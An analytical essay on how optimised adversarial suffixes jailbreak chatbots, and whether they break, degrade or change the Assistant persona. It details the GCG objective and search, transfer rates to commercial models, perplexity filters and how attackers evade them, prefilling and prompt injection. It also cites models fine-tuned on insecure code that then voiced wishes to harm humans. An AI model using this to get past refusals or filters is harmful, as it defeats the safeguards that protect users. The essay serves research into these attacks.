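# Optimised adversarial suffixes and the Assistant persona: does the model stop playing the Assistant, play it badly, or change its character?

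## The Assistant, the model that produces it, and the dispute

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request to make a chatbot comply when it would normally refuse. The strings tend to look like jumbled fragments, such as stray brackets, scraps of code or part of an instruction about grammar. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for finding them.

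Several researchers think of a chatbot as a character whose lines a language model writes. The dispute is about what an adversarial suffix does to that character. If these researchers are right, a suffix that turns refusal into compliance might make the model drop the character, write it badly, or write a changed one. It might also disable refusal and leave the character as it was.

### From predicting text to answering questions

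A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Zou and colleagues write the probability of the next token, given the $n$ tokens so far, as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities, one for each token in the reply. Each depends on all the tokens before it, so the first few words of a reply become part of the input for the rest.

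In pre-training, developers train a network to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations, which produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting text this well requires modelling the people in it. They gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job for months. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. They use "persona" to mean a character that a model learns to simulate in this way.

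*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across the documents of one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. A change in behaviour is therefore not necessarily a change of persona, since the situation may have changed instead. This matters for adversarial suffixes because they change the situation, if only by adding gibberish to the prompt.

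Developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot with a chat format, a document laid out as a dialogue with labelled turns for the user and the Assistant. The document often begins with a system prompt containing the developer's instructions. The user controls only the text in the user's turn, and the model continues the document from the start of the Assistant's turn. This works to some extent even with a base model. Askell and colleagues did it in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question.

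Next, in post-training, developers adjust the network's parameters on dialogues of this kind, reinforcing Assistant turns that are helpful and accurate and discouraging harmful ones. This teaches the Assistant to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. People mostly wrote earlier jailbreaks by hand, setting up scenarios that misled the model. An adversarial suffix is a jailbreak that a search algorithm writes.

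Some of the evidence comes from inside the network. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each token on the way to its prediction. At any one point they form a long list, which one can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which something of interest varies. Researchers can measure how far along a direction a model's activations lie, or push the activations along it, which they call steering. *The Assistant Axis* reports a direction that captures how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. Steering models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to identify as some other entity.

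A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to something a person can name. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for inner conflict in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active both when the model faced an ethical dilemma and when it processed stories about people facing one. Attention is the mechanism by which the network's computation at one token draws on earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. It allows the tokens of a suffix to influence the reply that follows.

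### The author and the character

Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story, so that people don't confuse the two. They think attributing beliefs or goals to the network itself is risky, whereas attributing them to a character is ordinary literary practice. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the plain-language summary of their post, gives the example of Hamlet, whose psychology one can sensibly discuss although he does not exist.

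One of their observations shows that the network that answers users as the Assistant can also produce text in which the Assistant doesn't appear. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, a request for a poem about cats without the chat format around it. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the sentence as though it were a metadata field in a programmer's notebook file.

The persona selection model is a claim about where the Assistant comes from. ("Model" here means a theory, unfortunately; everywhere else it means the network.) It has four parts. Pre-training gives the network a distribution over personas, and with it various hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence. If developers train on a reply $y$ to an input $x$, hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that reply gain weight and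 the others lose it. Writing $h$ for a hypothesis about the Assistant, one can put the idealised version as Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h)$$

The third part is that the outcome remains a distribution, so anything in the conversation can still shift which Assistant appears. The fourth is that this Assistant largely determines what the chatbot does, so predicting the chatbot means working out what the Assistant, as the network simulates it, would do.

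The authors do not claim that training strictly follows Bayes' rule, and they call the view that fine-tuning is nothing but conditioning somewhat too strong. But treating training episodes as evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is explains some odd results. Models fine-tuned to slip security holes into code went on to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. This fits because a person who quietly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. The broader malice did not appear when the user's prompt in the training data asked for insecure code, because doing what one was asked is poor evidence of malice.

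The third part also covers many-shot jailbreaks, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an Assistant complying with harmful requests and then adds a real request. According to the full text of *The persona selection model*, those examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. Anyone reading the examples can see what they are evidence of, but a suffix contains nothing comparable to read.

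The authors also do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does, that post-training teaches no new capabilities, that the Assistant is one coherent persona across all contexts, that the model always stays in character, or that its simulation is perfect. These disclaimers are broad enough to allow for a suffix that makes the model break character, one that spoils the simulation, and one that brings out a different Assistant. A finding about suffixes is therefore unlikely to refute the theory outright, but it can show which of these three explanations the theory has to rely on.

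Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, Hubinger, Shanahan and their respective colleagues in 2023, Byrnes in 2024 and nostalgebraist in 2025. Newer work has mostly supported it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could carry over to the Assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about it. One would expect this if the network represents the Assistant with much the same machinery as it uses for people in stories.

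Still, it remains a hypothesis, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* presents it as one. A commenter on the forum copy of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result too. Most people who write insecure code are merely careless, so benign fine-tuned models would also have fit. A reply, judging by its wording from one of the post's authors, said that the relevant comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, and that malice had become more common than it was then, however rare it is among programmers. That seems a fair answer for the insecure code. The commenter's broader request for surprising predictions made in advance is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to suffixes, because the post explains them after the fact.

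Others doubt that the Assistant is one character among many. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses whether a model being the Assistant differs in kind from a model role-playing John F. Kennedy. Post-training may break the symmetry between them. Or the difference may be that Kennedy existed outside the model and the Assistant never did. If so, there is no original for the model to get wrong, which makes it hard to say that a model is playing the Assistant incorrectly. Developers are not much help in supplying an original either. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* concedes that even the people shaping the Assistant "don't fully know" who it is.

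### The disputed passage

Marks and colleagues discuss suffixes in a part of their post about behaviour that looks un-humanlike and so seems to count against their view. Their other examples include chatbots that miscount the letters in "strawberry" or contradict themselves about whether 3 + 5 is 8. They give a general answer to these, using an analogy. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. In both cases the author could still be trying to write the character. There would be reason to doubt this only if the line served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

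They then print one of Zou and colleagues' strings and say they are "skeptical" that the model represents the Assistant as more likely to comply when a request contains it. They concede that this appears to be in tension with their view. The tension is between three claims that cannot all be true: that the chatbot does what the model represents the Assistant as disposed to do, that the model does not represent the Assistant as more disposed to comply because of some gibberish, and that the chatbot complies when the gibberish is present.

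On their account, the first step fails. They believe that the attacks "likely operate at the level of the LLM" (the large language model) and exploit "bugs" that corrupt its rendition of the Assistant. They point out that the search looks for a string that makes the response open compliantly, with words like "Sure, here is". Their theory predicts that the model then infers from this opening that the Assistant is most likely complying, and continues accordingly. They conclude that the model is still simulating the Assistant, "but doing so badly", and they liken the attack to making a character behave differently by intoxicating the story's author.

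The passage is short and hedged ("we believe", "likely", "roughly analogous"), and it offers no measurement of what happens inside an attacked model. It also doesn't distinguish the model's output probabilities from any representation it may have of who the Assistant is. In terms of output probabilities, the model does treat the Assistant as likelier to comply when the string is present, because the search selected the string for making a compliant opening more probable. The scepticism in the passage is therefore meaningful only if it concerns a representation of the Assistant that stays the same while the words change. Experiments could try to establish whether such a representation exists and whether the string leaves it unchanged.

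The suffix attack is also less like the strawberry error than its place in the post suggests. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" probably lacks the information to do better, whereas a model attacked with a suffix does better whenever it gets the same request without the string. A missing capability therefore doesn't explain the failure, or at least not in the same way, so calling it a "bug" leaves more unexplained than it does for the miscount.

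Two slips in the passage could confuse a reader looking for its source. The post cites the 2023 paper first as the work of "Zou" and a few lines later as the work of "Zhou". Both names refer to the same paper, whose first author is Andy Zou. The post also calls the string a "prefix", where Zou and colleagues call it a suffix. The string comes between the user's request and the Assistant's turn, so it is a suffix to the request and, loosely, a prefix to the response. "Suffix" is the better word, because a prefix to the response sounds like prefilling, a different technique in which the attacker writes the first words of the Assistant's response and the model continues from there. With a suffix, the model writes the compliant opening itself.

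### The reader's reply and the four explanations

A reader commenting on this passage under *The persona selection model* asked why the authors had settled on bad simulation in particular. The reader suggested that the attack might have "persuaded" the author in the analogy to let the character's personality evolve quickly, rather than making the author drunk. The reader admitted that the analogy was crude, but suggested that what looks like noise to a person might read to the model as an instruction that the Assistant "should give in to its base desire to please". This disputes the second of the three steps, that the string is meaningless to the model.

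In the same comment, the reader suggested a possible mechanism but called it unproven. A network has to fit many concepts into a limited activation space, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Two concepts that never occur together in the training text can share some of the space without interfering with each other. An input that does bring them together might then make one concept register as the other. A string of nonsense could therefore activate something like "the Assistant is eager to please" without resembling any sentence that means it. This mechanism would partly support both sides of the dispute. Interference between directions is a bug, but its effect would be that the model represents a different Assistant and then writes that Assistant well. By August 2026 the thread showed no reply from the authors.

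That leaves three explanations, one of which Marks and colleagues raise and reject. The first, *stopping*, is that the suffix makes the model stop simulating the Assistant, so the response comes from another persona or from none. The second, *degraded simulation*, is that the model still simulates the Assistant but does so inaccurately, producing a response the Assistant would not give. The third, *character shift*, is that the model accurately simulates an Assistant whose disposition the suffix has changed.

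A piece of notation helps to keep the last two apart. *R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to act out a given persona, splits a model's behaviour into persona selection and persona realisation. Leaving out its term for a written persona description, the split is

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \int q(z \mid x)\, P(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

where $x$ is the context, $z$ the state of the persona and $\tau$ the resulting behaviour. Character shift would be a change in $q$, the weight that the context gives to each possible persona. Degraded simulation would leave $q$ alone and disturb $P$, the step from a persona to its words. The paper is explicit that this describes what a model does and need not match separate parts of the network, so writing the equation down does not show that the two explanations differ in anything one could measure.

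Neither Marks and colleagues nor the reader considers a fourth possibility for suffixes, *refusal bypass*, in which the suffix disables a partly separate refusal mechanism and leaves the character as it was. The equation has no separate term for this. Marks and colleagues come close to the idea elsewhere in the post, when they discuss how post-training might change a model without giving it goals of its own. They suggest that a model trained never to output sexual content may be running its simulation as before and passing the result through a "content filter". If refusal of harmful requests works in a similar way, a suffix could switch off the filter without impairing the simulation or changing the character.

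## What the suffix is optimised for and what it achieves

A search program picks each adversarial suffix from an enormous number of possible strings, so any explanation of what the suffix does has to fit how the program chose it. Zou and colleagues scored every candidate by a single number computed from the model's next-token probabilities, using a formula with no term for refusal, harm or the Assistant.

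### The loss

The attacker begins by writing the words with which the reply should open. If the request is for instructions to build a bomb, those words are "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". The program then looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with exactly this text. The quantity it minimises, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

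Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input of $n$ tokens, which includes the system prompt, the labels of the chat format, the request and the suffix. The target, $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$, is the $H$ tokens of the compliant opening, which come straight after the input. Its probability $p$ is a product of $H$ next-token probabilities, so the loss is a sum of $H$ terms, one for each token. A loss of 0 would mean that $p$ is 1, a loss of 0.7 means that it is about 0.5, and a loss of 4.6 means that it is about 0.01.

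The program may change only the suffix, so the full problem is

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of positions that the suffix occupies, $|\mathcal{I}|$ is how many there are, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Any token may go in any position, and nothing requires neighbouring tokens to make sense together. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, ten positions already allow more than $10^{44}$ strings.

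Zou and colleagues relied on the model's tendency to continue a response the way it began, rather than making the harmful answer itself the target. They decided against that target because a request has many possible answers, and the one they chose might not be the one the model was most likely to give. It would also have tied the suffix to a single request.

### The search

The program starts from an arbitrary string, such as a row of exclamation marks. At each step it computes gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to small changes in the input, and uses them to propose swaps of single tokens. These estimates are rough because replacing a token is not a small change, so the program runs the model on a sample of the proposed strings and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Zou and colleagues call the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. They add up the losses over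 a set of requests to get a suffix that works on many requests, and over several models too if it should work on those.

The method may depend less on gradients than its name implies. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used it for a different attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time when they proposed candidates at random, and about 25% when they used gradients to propose them. Most of the method's success seems to come from choosing among the candidates by the model's own probabilities.

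Gibberish achieves little without that selection. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) includes a control that gives each request one suffix of random tokens, with no searching, and reports that such suffixes do not account for the attack's success. This bears on the comparison that Marks and colleagues draw with an intoxicated author. If nonsense in general confused the model into complying, any nonsense of similar length should work, so the comparison fits only if the intoxicating effect depends on which tokens the suffix contains.

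### Why the target repeats the request

If the target were only the word "Sure", the program could lower the loss without getting the model to answer the user's request. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that amounts to "Nevermind, tell me a joke", to which the model would very probably reply with "Sure" and then a joke. They therefore made the target name what the user asked for, so that a reply about something else would score badly.

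Something close to the joke case has since happened. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a search for one suffix that would work on many harmful requests to two Qwen2.5 models. The models did comply, but on unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, so the suffix had in effect changed the question. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, their replies averaged 0.05 and 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

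The search keeps whatever tokens lower the loss, and the resulting strings are sometimes partly readable. One of Zou and colleagues' strings contains a fragment that reads as an instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front of it. This roughly describes the target, although the search started from an arbitrary string and did not favour English. Other strings show no such structure. The string also doesn't have to be a suffix. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes a version of the search that uses the same objective to optimise tokens placed before the request.

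So the objective does not specify a persona. Suppose that one string makes the model write a reckless Assistant, another makes it abandon the Assistant for some other character, and a third only disables refusal. If all three make the opening equally probable, they get the same score, and chance determines which one the search finds. The attacker's aim therefore gives no reason to prefer the "bug" explanation to a change of character. Different suffixes may also work in different ways, in which case the dispute has no single answer.

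### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested the method mainly on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on conversations with ChatGPT. With a separate suffix for each request, they got Vicuna to attempt 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. A single suffix fitted to 25 requests at once worked on 98% of 100 requests not used in the search. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to attack. Separate suffixes succeeded on 56% of requests, but a single suffix fitted to 25 requests succeeded on 84% of new ones.

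The paper became famous for showing that suffixes found on open models transferred to commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see. The introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. The detailed results, over 388 requests, are less uniform, and the figures in different parts of the paper don't quite agree. The percentages below come from the main comparison.

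| What the user sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request and a plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request and one suffix, found on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| The request with several suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

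The highest rates thus come from allowing the attacker several attempts, and a single suffix succeeded much less often. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight replies each time and counted a success if any one complied.

The second row matters for the dispute because telling these models in plain English to start with "Sure" hardly worked. The suffix must therefore do more than give an obliging Assistant the same instruction in garbled form, or it must work by a route that the plain instruction doesn't take.

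When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one long string, the attack's success rate rose to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell to 24.2% on GPT-4. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked the user to clarify, as one would expect a well-simulated Assistant to do with a confusing message. At least in that case, visible confusion made the model less compliant.

Zou and colleagues guessed that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs helped suffixes found on Vicuna work on GPT-3.5. Researchers on image classifiers already knew that attacks transfer more easily between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between independent models. Zou and colleagues suggested testing their guess by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on the originals improved. They did part of this test and found that suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's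 outputs had the best average success across a set of commercial models. But an average over several models doesn't show that the gain was specific to Claude, as their guess would predict. The low figure for Claude 2 may also have another cause, because the chat interface seemed to have a content filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model.

Longer searches could also make transfer worse. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of a search and then declined, while the loss on the source models levelled off. Apparently the search first finds something that many models respond to and later fits the string to peculiarities of the source models.

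### The challenge to universal transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on the same source models and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They used a separate safety classifier to judge the replies, because they thought the earlier check for particular phrases was brittle. They also subtracted the success rate of the plain request to measure only what the suffix added.

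Transfer was patchy. It was worst for models trained for safety on preferences between replies, rather than only on examples of good replies. On three of these models (Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Starling-7B), the suffixes did not raise the success rate on average. Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Even a search run directly on the larger model raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. This is hard to reconcile with the high success rates that Zou and colleagues report for the 7B model. However, the two groups used different requests and judges, and Meade and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs of the search.

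Models that had only imitated good replies were much easier targets. Meade and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a base Llama 2 on ordinary conversations, with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy learned to refuse very well, giving harmful replies 0.2% of the time across five sets of harmful requests, against 0% for the original. But suffixes began to work on the copy within the first few steps of the search, while they worked on the original only slowly and unreliably. Two models can therefore present nearly the same Assistant to an ordinary user and still differ greatly in how easily a suffix makes them comply. On the persona selection model, the copy may have learned a shallower version of the character, or the character may be the same and the original may have a sturdier refusal mechanism.

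Meade and colleagues confirmed some of the earlier results. They found that suffixes fitted to 25 requests still worked on new ones for the imitation models, including requests for hate speech, a subject absent from the search. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that this method doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, and they explicitly do not claim that no such suffixes exist.

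### Against the models and defences of 2025 and 2026

Suffixes optimised on the open models of 2023 do poorly against newer commercial models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave each attack 15 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. They also tried each plain request 15 times, a baseline that many comparisons omit. The figures are the percentages of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

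| Model | Plain request | With GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |

Vicuna complies with most of these requests without a suffix if someone asks often enough, so its well-known vulnerability is weaker evidence that suffixes work than it appears. On Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, the suffixes did slightly worse than no suffix. Luo and Han tested a related attack, whose search also penalises refusals, on two small models from 2026. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini and 28.5% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They left out the strongest commercial models because attacks had almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs.

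Hofer and colleagues found much the same for prompt injection. Strings optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. They succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent can obey a planted instruction without overcoming a refusal, so these figures are better evidence about how well optimised strings transfer between models than about what happens to the Assistant persona.

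Suffixes may still matter. Another attack in Luo and Han's comparison puts a suffix inside a long readable template, and it succeeded on 74% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini and 96% of those to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though those figures don't separate the suffix's effect from the template's. All of these tests also used strings found on other models, because outsiders can't compute a commercial model's gradients. A suffix that works on a commercial model could still exist even if few transfer to it.

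On open models, an attacker can often skip the search for a suffix and write the compliant opening directly into the model's reply. *Sockpuppetting*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that trying three such prefilled openings succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 99% to Qwen3-8B, but only 22% to Gemma-7B. Prefilling's largest advantage over the paper's own reproduction of GCG was 82 percentage points.

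### How unlike ordinary text the strings are

The most successful cheap defence uses the same kind of probability as the attack. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text $X$ of $|X|$ tokens, its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack raises the probability of the reply without constraining the probability of the prompt, so the prompt usually ends up with a very high perplexity.

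Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built a filter from this. It rejected any prompt whose perplexity exceeded the highest found in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. On four of five models no prompt with a GCG suffix got through, and on the fifth 1% did. A version that checks the text in short windows caught them all. But the filters also rejected between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and up to 16% for one model, which would be intolerable in a product.

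An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss. When Jain and colleagues tried this, giving low perplexity more weight soon made the attack no more successful than the plain request. At about that point, only 20% of the strings passed the windowed filter. At least with the search methods of 2023, much of the strings' effectiveness seems to have depended on their high perplexity.

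Not all jailbreaks use strange text. In Luo and Han's tests, a perplexity filter cut the success rate of the refusal-penalising suffix attack from 93% to 1% on Vicuna and from 94% to 2% on GPT-3.5. It made almost no difference to four other attacks, which used mostly readable text. One of these was the template with a suffix inside it, which presumably passed the filter because a long stretch of ordinary prose lowered the average perplexity.

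The filters show that suffixes are very unlike the text on which developers train the Assistant, so that text would give the model little evidence about how the Assistant treats a request with such a string attached. Marks and colleagues could take this as support, since bugs tend to appear in untested cases. But perplexity measures only how unexpected the string was to the model, not how the model interpreted it.

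*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examines triggers that make a model produce racist text. In the model's internal representations, these triggers lay closest to the racist text that the search had targeted and to other sentences with similar meanings. The paper hypothesises that the model treats the gibberish as meaningful input. The findings are preliminary and the target was not an Assistant's compliance, but they make the suggestion that noise to a person might be an instruction to the model less far-fetched.

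### What universality and transfer can show

A suffix that works on requests that weren't used in the search for it must affect something that many refusals share, not just exploit the wording of one request. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) reasoned similarly about images in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They found barely visible changes that each made a network misclassify most images and often worked on other networks too. They inferred that the boundaries these networks draw between classes have related shapes.

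In a chatbot, the shared element could be a refusal mechanism that handles every kind of harmful request, as in the refusal-bypass account. It could equally be the Assistant's disposition, since a character who has become eager to please would help with both bombs and hate speech. A model that has stopped simulating the Assistant might also refuse nothing. Universality is evidence against one crude form of degraded simulation, in which the suffix scrambles the character at random, because random damage would be unlikely to make the model comply coherently with dozens of unrelated requests. The view of Marks and colleagues doesn't require random damage, since a bug can be quite specific.

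*SALSA* (2026), a paper on generating suffixes automatically, draws a bolder inference from transfer between models, that the cause lies in what the models have in common. Its generator was trained on suffixes found against three families of open models and tested on others, and the paper concludes that the suffixes reflect "a shared adversarial structure in prompt space". Zou and colleagues mention a 2019 theory by Ilyas and colleagues that would explain such sharing. On that theory, networks learn patterns that do predict the right answer in their training data but that people don't notice, and different networks trained on similar data learn the same ones. A suffix that used such a pattern would be exploiting something the model had learned correctly, so "bug" would be a slightly misleading word for it.

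The failures of transfer point the other way. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat come from the same developer and presumably portray much the same Assistant. If a suffix gave one model evidence about the Assistant's character, as a prompt full of compliant examples does, we would expect it to work on the other too. The failure to transfer suggests that the suffix depends on details of a particular network, which weakly supports Marks and colleagues' view that the attack works below the level of the character. The support is weak because the searches on these models often failed even on the model they targeted, and because two networks could represent the same trait differently, so that a string that triggers it in one does nothing in the other.

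Successful transfer doesn't establish a common cause either. A search over several models adds their losses, and one string can lower each loss for a different reason. In Zou and colleagues' results, the best suffix found on Vicuna models alone succeeded on 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, and one found on Vicuna and Guanaco models together succeeded on 37.6%. The second suffix may work in a more general way, or it may combine two separate tricks, only one of which worked on Claude.

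## The competing explanations stated exactly

All four explanations can accommodate suffixes that work on many requests and several models. To find observations that would separate them, it helps to write them in a common form. Suppose that each reply comes from one of several characters and that the prompt determines how likely each character is. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

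$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} w(c \mid x)\, q(y \mid c, x)$$

where $c$ is a character, $w(c \mid x)$ is the weight that the prompt gives to that character, and $q(y \mid c, x)$ is the probability of the reply when the model is writing that character. The weights add up to 1. This is the earlier split between persona selection and persona realisation, except that $q$ now stands for the realisation. One of the entries has to be a catch-all for everything that isn't the Assistant, including text with no speaker, such as computer code.

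The prompt appears in both factors because a character can behave differently in different situations. A change in $q$ therefore means the model is playing the Assistant badly only if $q$ differs from how the Assistant, as the model represents it, would behave in that situation.

### Four changes to one formula

If the model stops playing the Assistant, weight moves from the Assistant to the catch-all. Something like this happens without a suffix when a user asks a chatbot to repeat one word many times. Marks and colleagues report that the output can eventually degenerate into text resembling the training documents, and they interpret this as the Assistant breaking down.

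In a character shift, weight moves from an Assistant that refuses to a more compliant one, and the model simulates both accurately. In degraded simulation, the weights do not change, but $q$ for the refusing Assistant becomes inaccurate, so the model writes compliant words for a character it still represents as unwilling.

Refusal bypass needs an extra part, a gate on the output:

$$p(y \mid x) = g(x)\, r(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - g(x)\bigr) \sum_{c} w(c \mid x)\, q(y \mid c, x)$$

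Here $g(x)$ is the probability that the refusal mechanism fires, and $r$ is the distribution of refusals it produces. The suffix lowers $g$ and changes nothing else.

If the Assistant character would itself turn down nearly every harmful request, a suffix that disabled the refusal gate would achieve almost nothing. The refusal-bypass explanation therefore implies that much of the Assistant's good behaviour doesn't come from its character. This fits poorly with the persona selection model, which would normally treat reluctance to help with bombs as one of the Assistant's traits.

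Some evidence suggests that such a gate could exist. Most features of a post-trained model were already present in its base model, but Marks and colleagues cite work that found a few new ones (under 1% in one study), which often relate to refusal. They leave open whether these features extend the Assistant persona or were learned from scratch. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without the chat format, and it always changed the subject. The Assistant isn't a speaker in that document, so its reluctance doesn't obviously explain the result. But they suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, which would explain the result without a gate.

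### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Without a suffix, a harmful request gives a weight of 0.98 to a refusing Assistant, 0.01 to a compliant Assistant and 0.01 to anything that isn't the Assistant. The refusing Assistant complies 1% of the time and the other two comply 95% of the time. Overall compliance is

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.95 = 0.0288$$

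or about 3%. Now suppose that a suffix either takes 0.95 of the weight from the refusing Assistant and gives it to one of the others, or leaves the weights alone and raises the refusing Assistant's compliance rate to 0.90.

| | Weight: refusing Assistant | Weight: compliant Assistant | Weight: not the Assistant | Refusing Assistant's compliance rate | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
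| No suffix | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Stopping | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 92% |
| Character shift | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% |
| Degraded simulation | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90% |

A gate can give the same figures. If the character behind it would comply 95% of the time and the gate fires 97% of the time, compliance is again about 3%. A suffix that cuts the firing rate to 5% raises compliance to about 90%. An attack's success rate is therefore not evidence for one explanation over another.

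Recording the full text of the replies to one prompt wouldn't be enough either, because one can always describe the same sum in another way. One could count a badly played Assistant as a new character that has gained weight, and the gate's refusals as the lines of another speaker. To rule this out, a character has to be something that stays the same across many prompts, so that its answer to one question helps predict its answers to others. Tests of the explanations therefore need more than one kind of question.

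### A theorem about prompts that shift the weights

Stopping and character shift both require the prompt to move weight between components. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can always do this. They score sentences for a given behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they write the model's distribution over text as

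$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\, \mathbb{P}_{-} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{P}_{+}$$

where $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ is an ill-behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_{+}$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. This assumes very little by itself, since one can split any distribution in two.

The theorem needs more than the split. The weight $\alpha$ must be above zero. The ill-behaved component must have an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the well-behaved component. If one samples a series of sentences $s$ from $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ and then one more, $s_{n+1}$, the ill-behaved component must predict the new sentence better by an average margin of more than some positive $\beta$, however long the series:

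$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\mathbb{P}_{-}(s_{n+1} \mid s)}{\mathbb{P}_{+}(s_{n+1} \mid s)}\right] > \beta$$

Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. It needs a length of only

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

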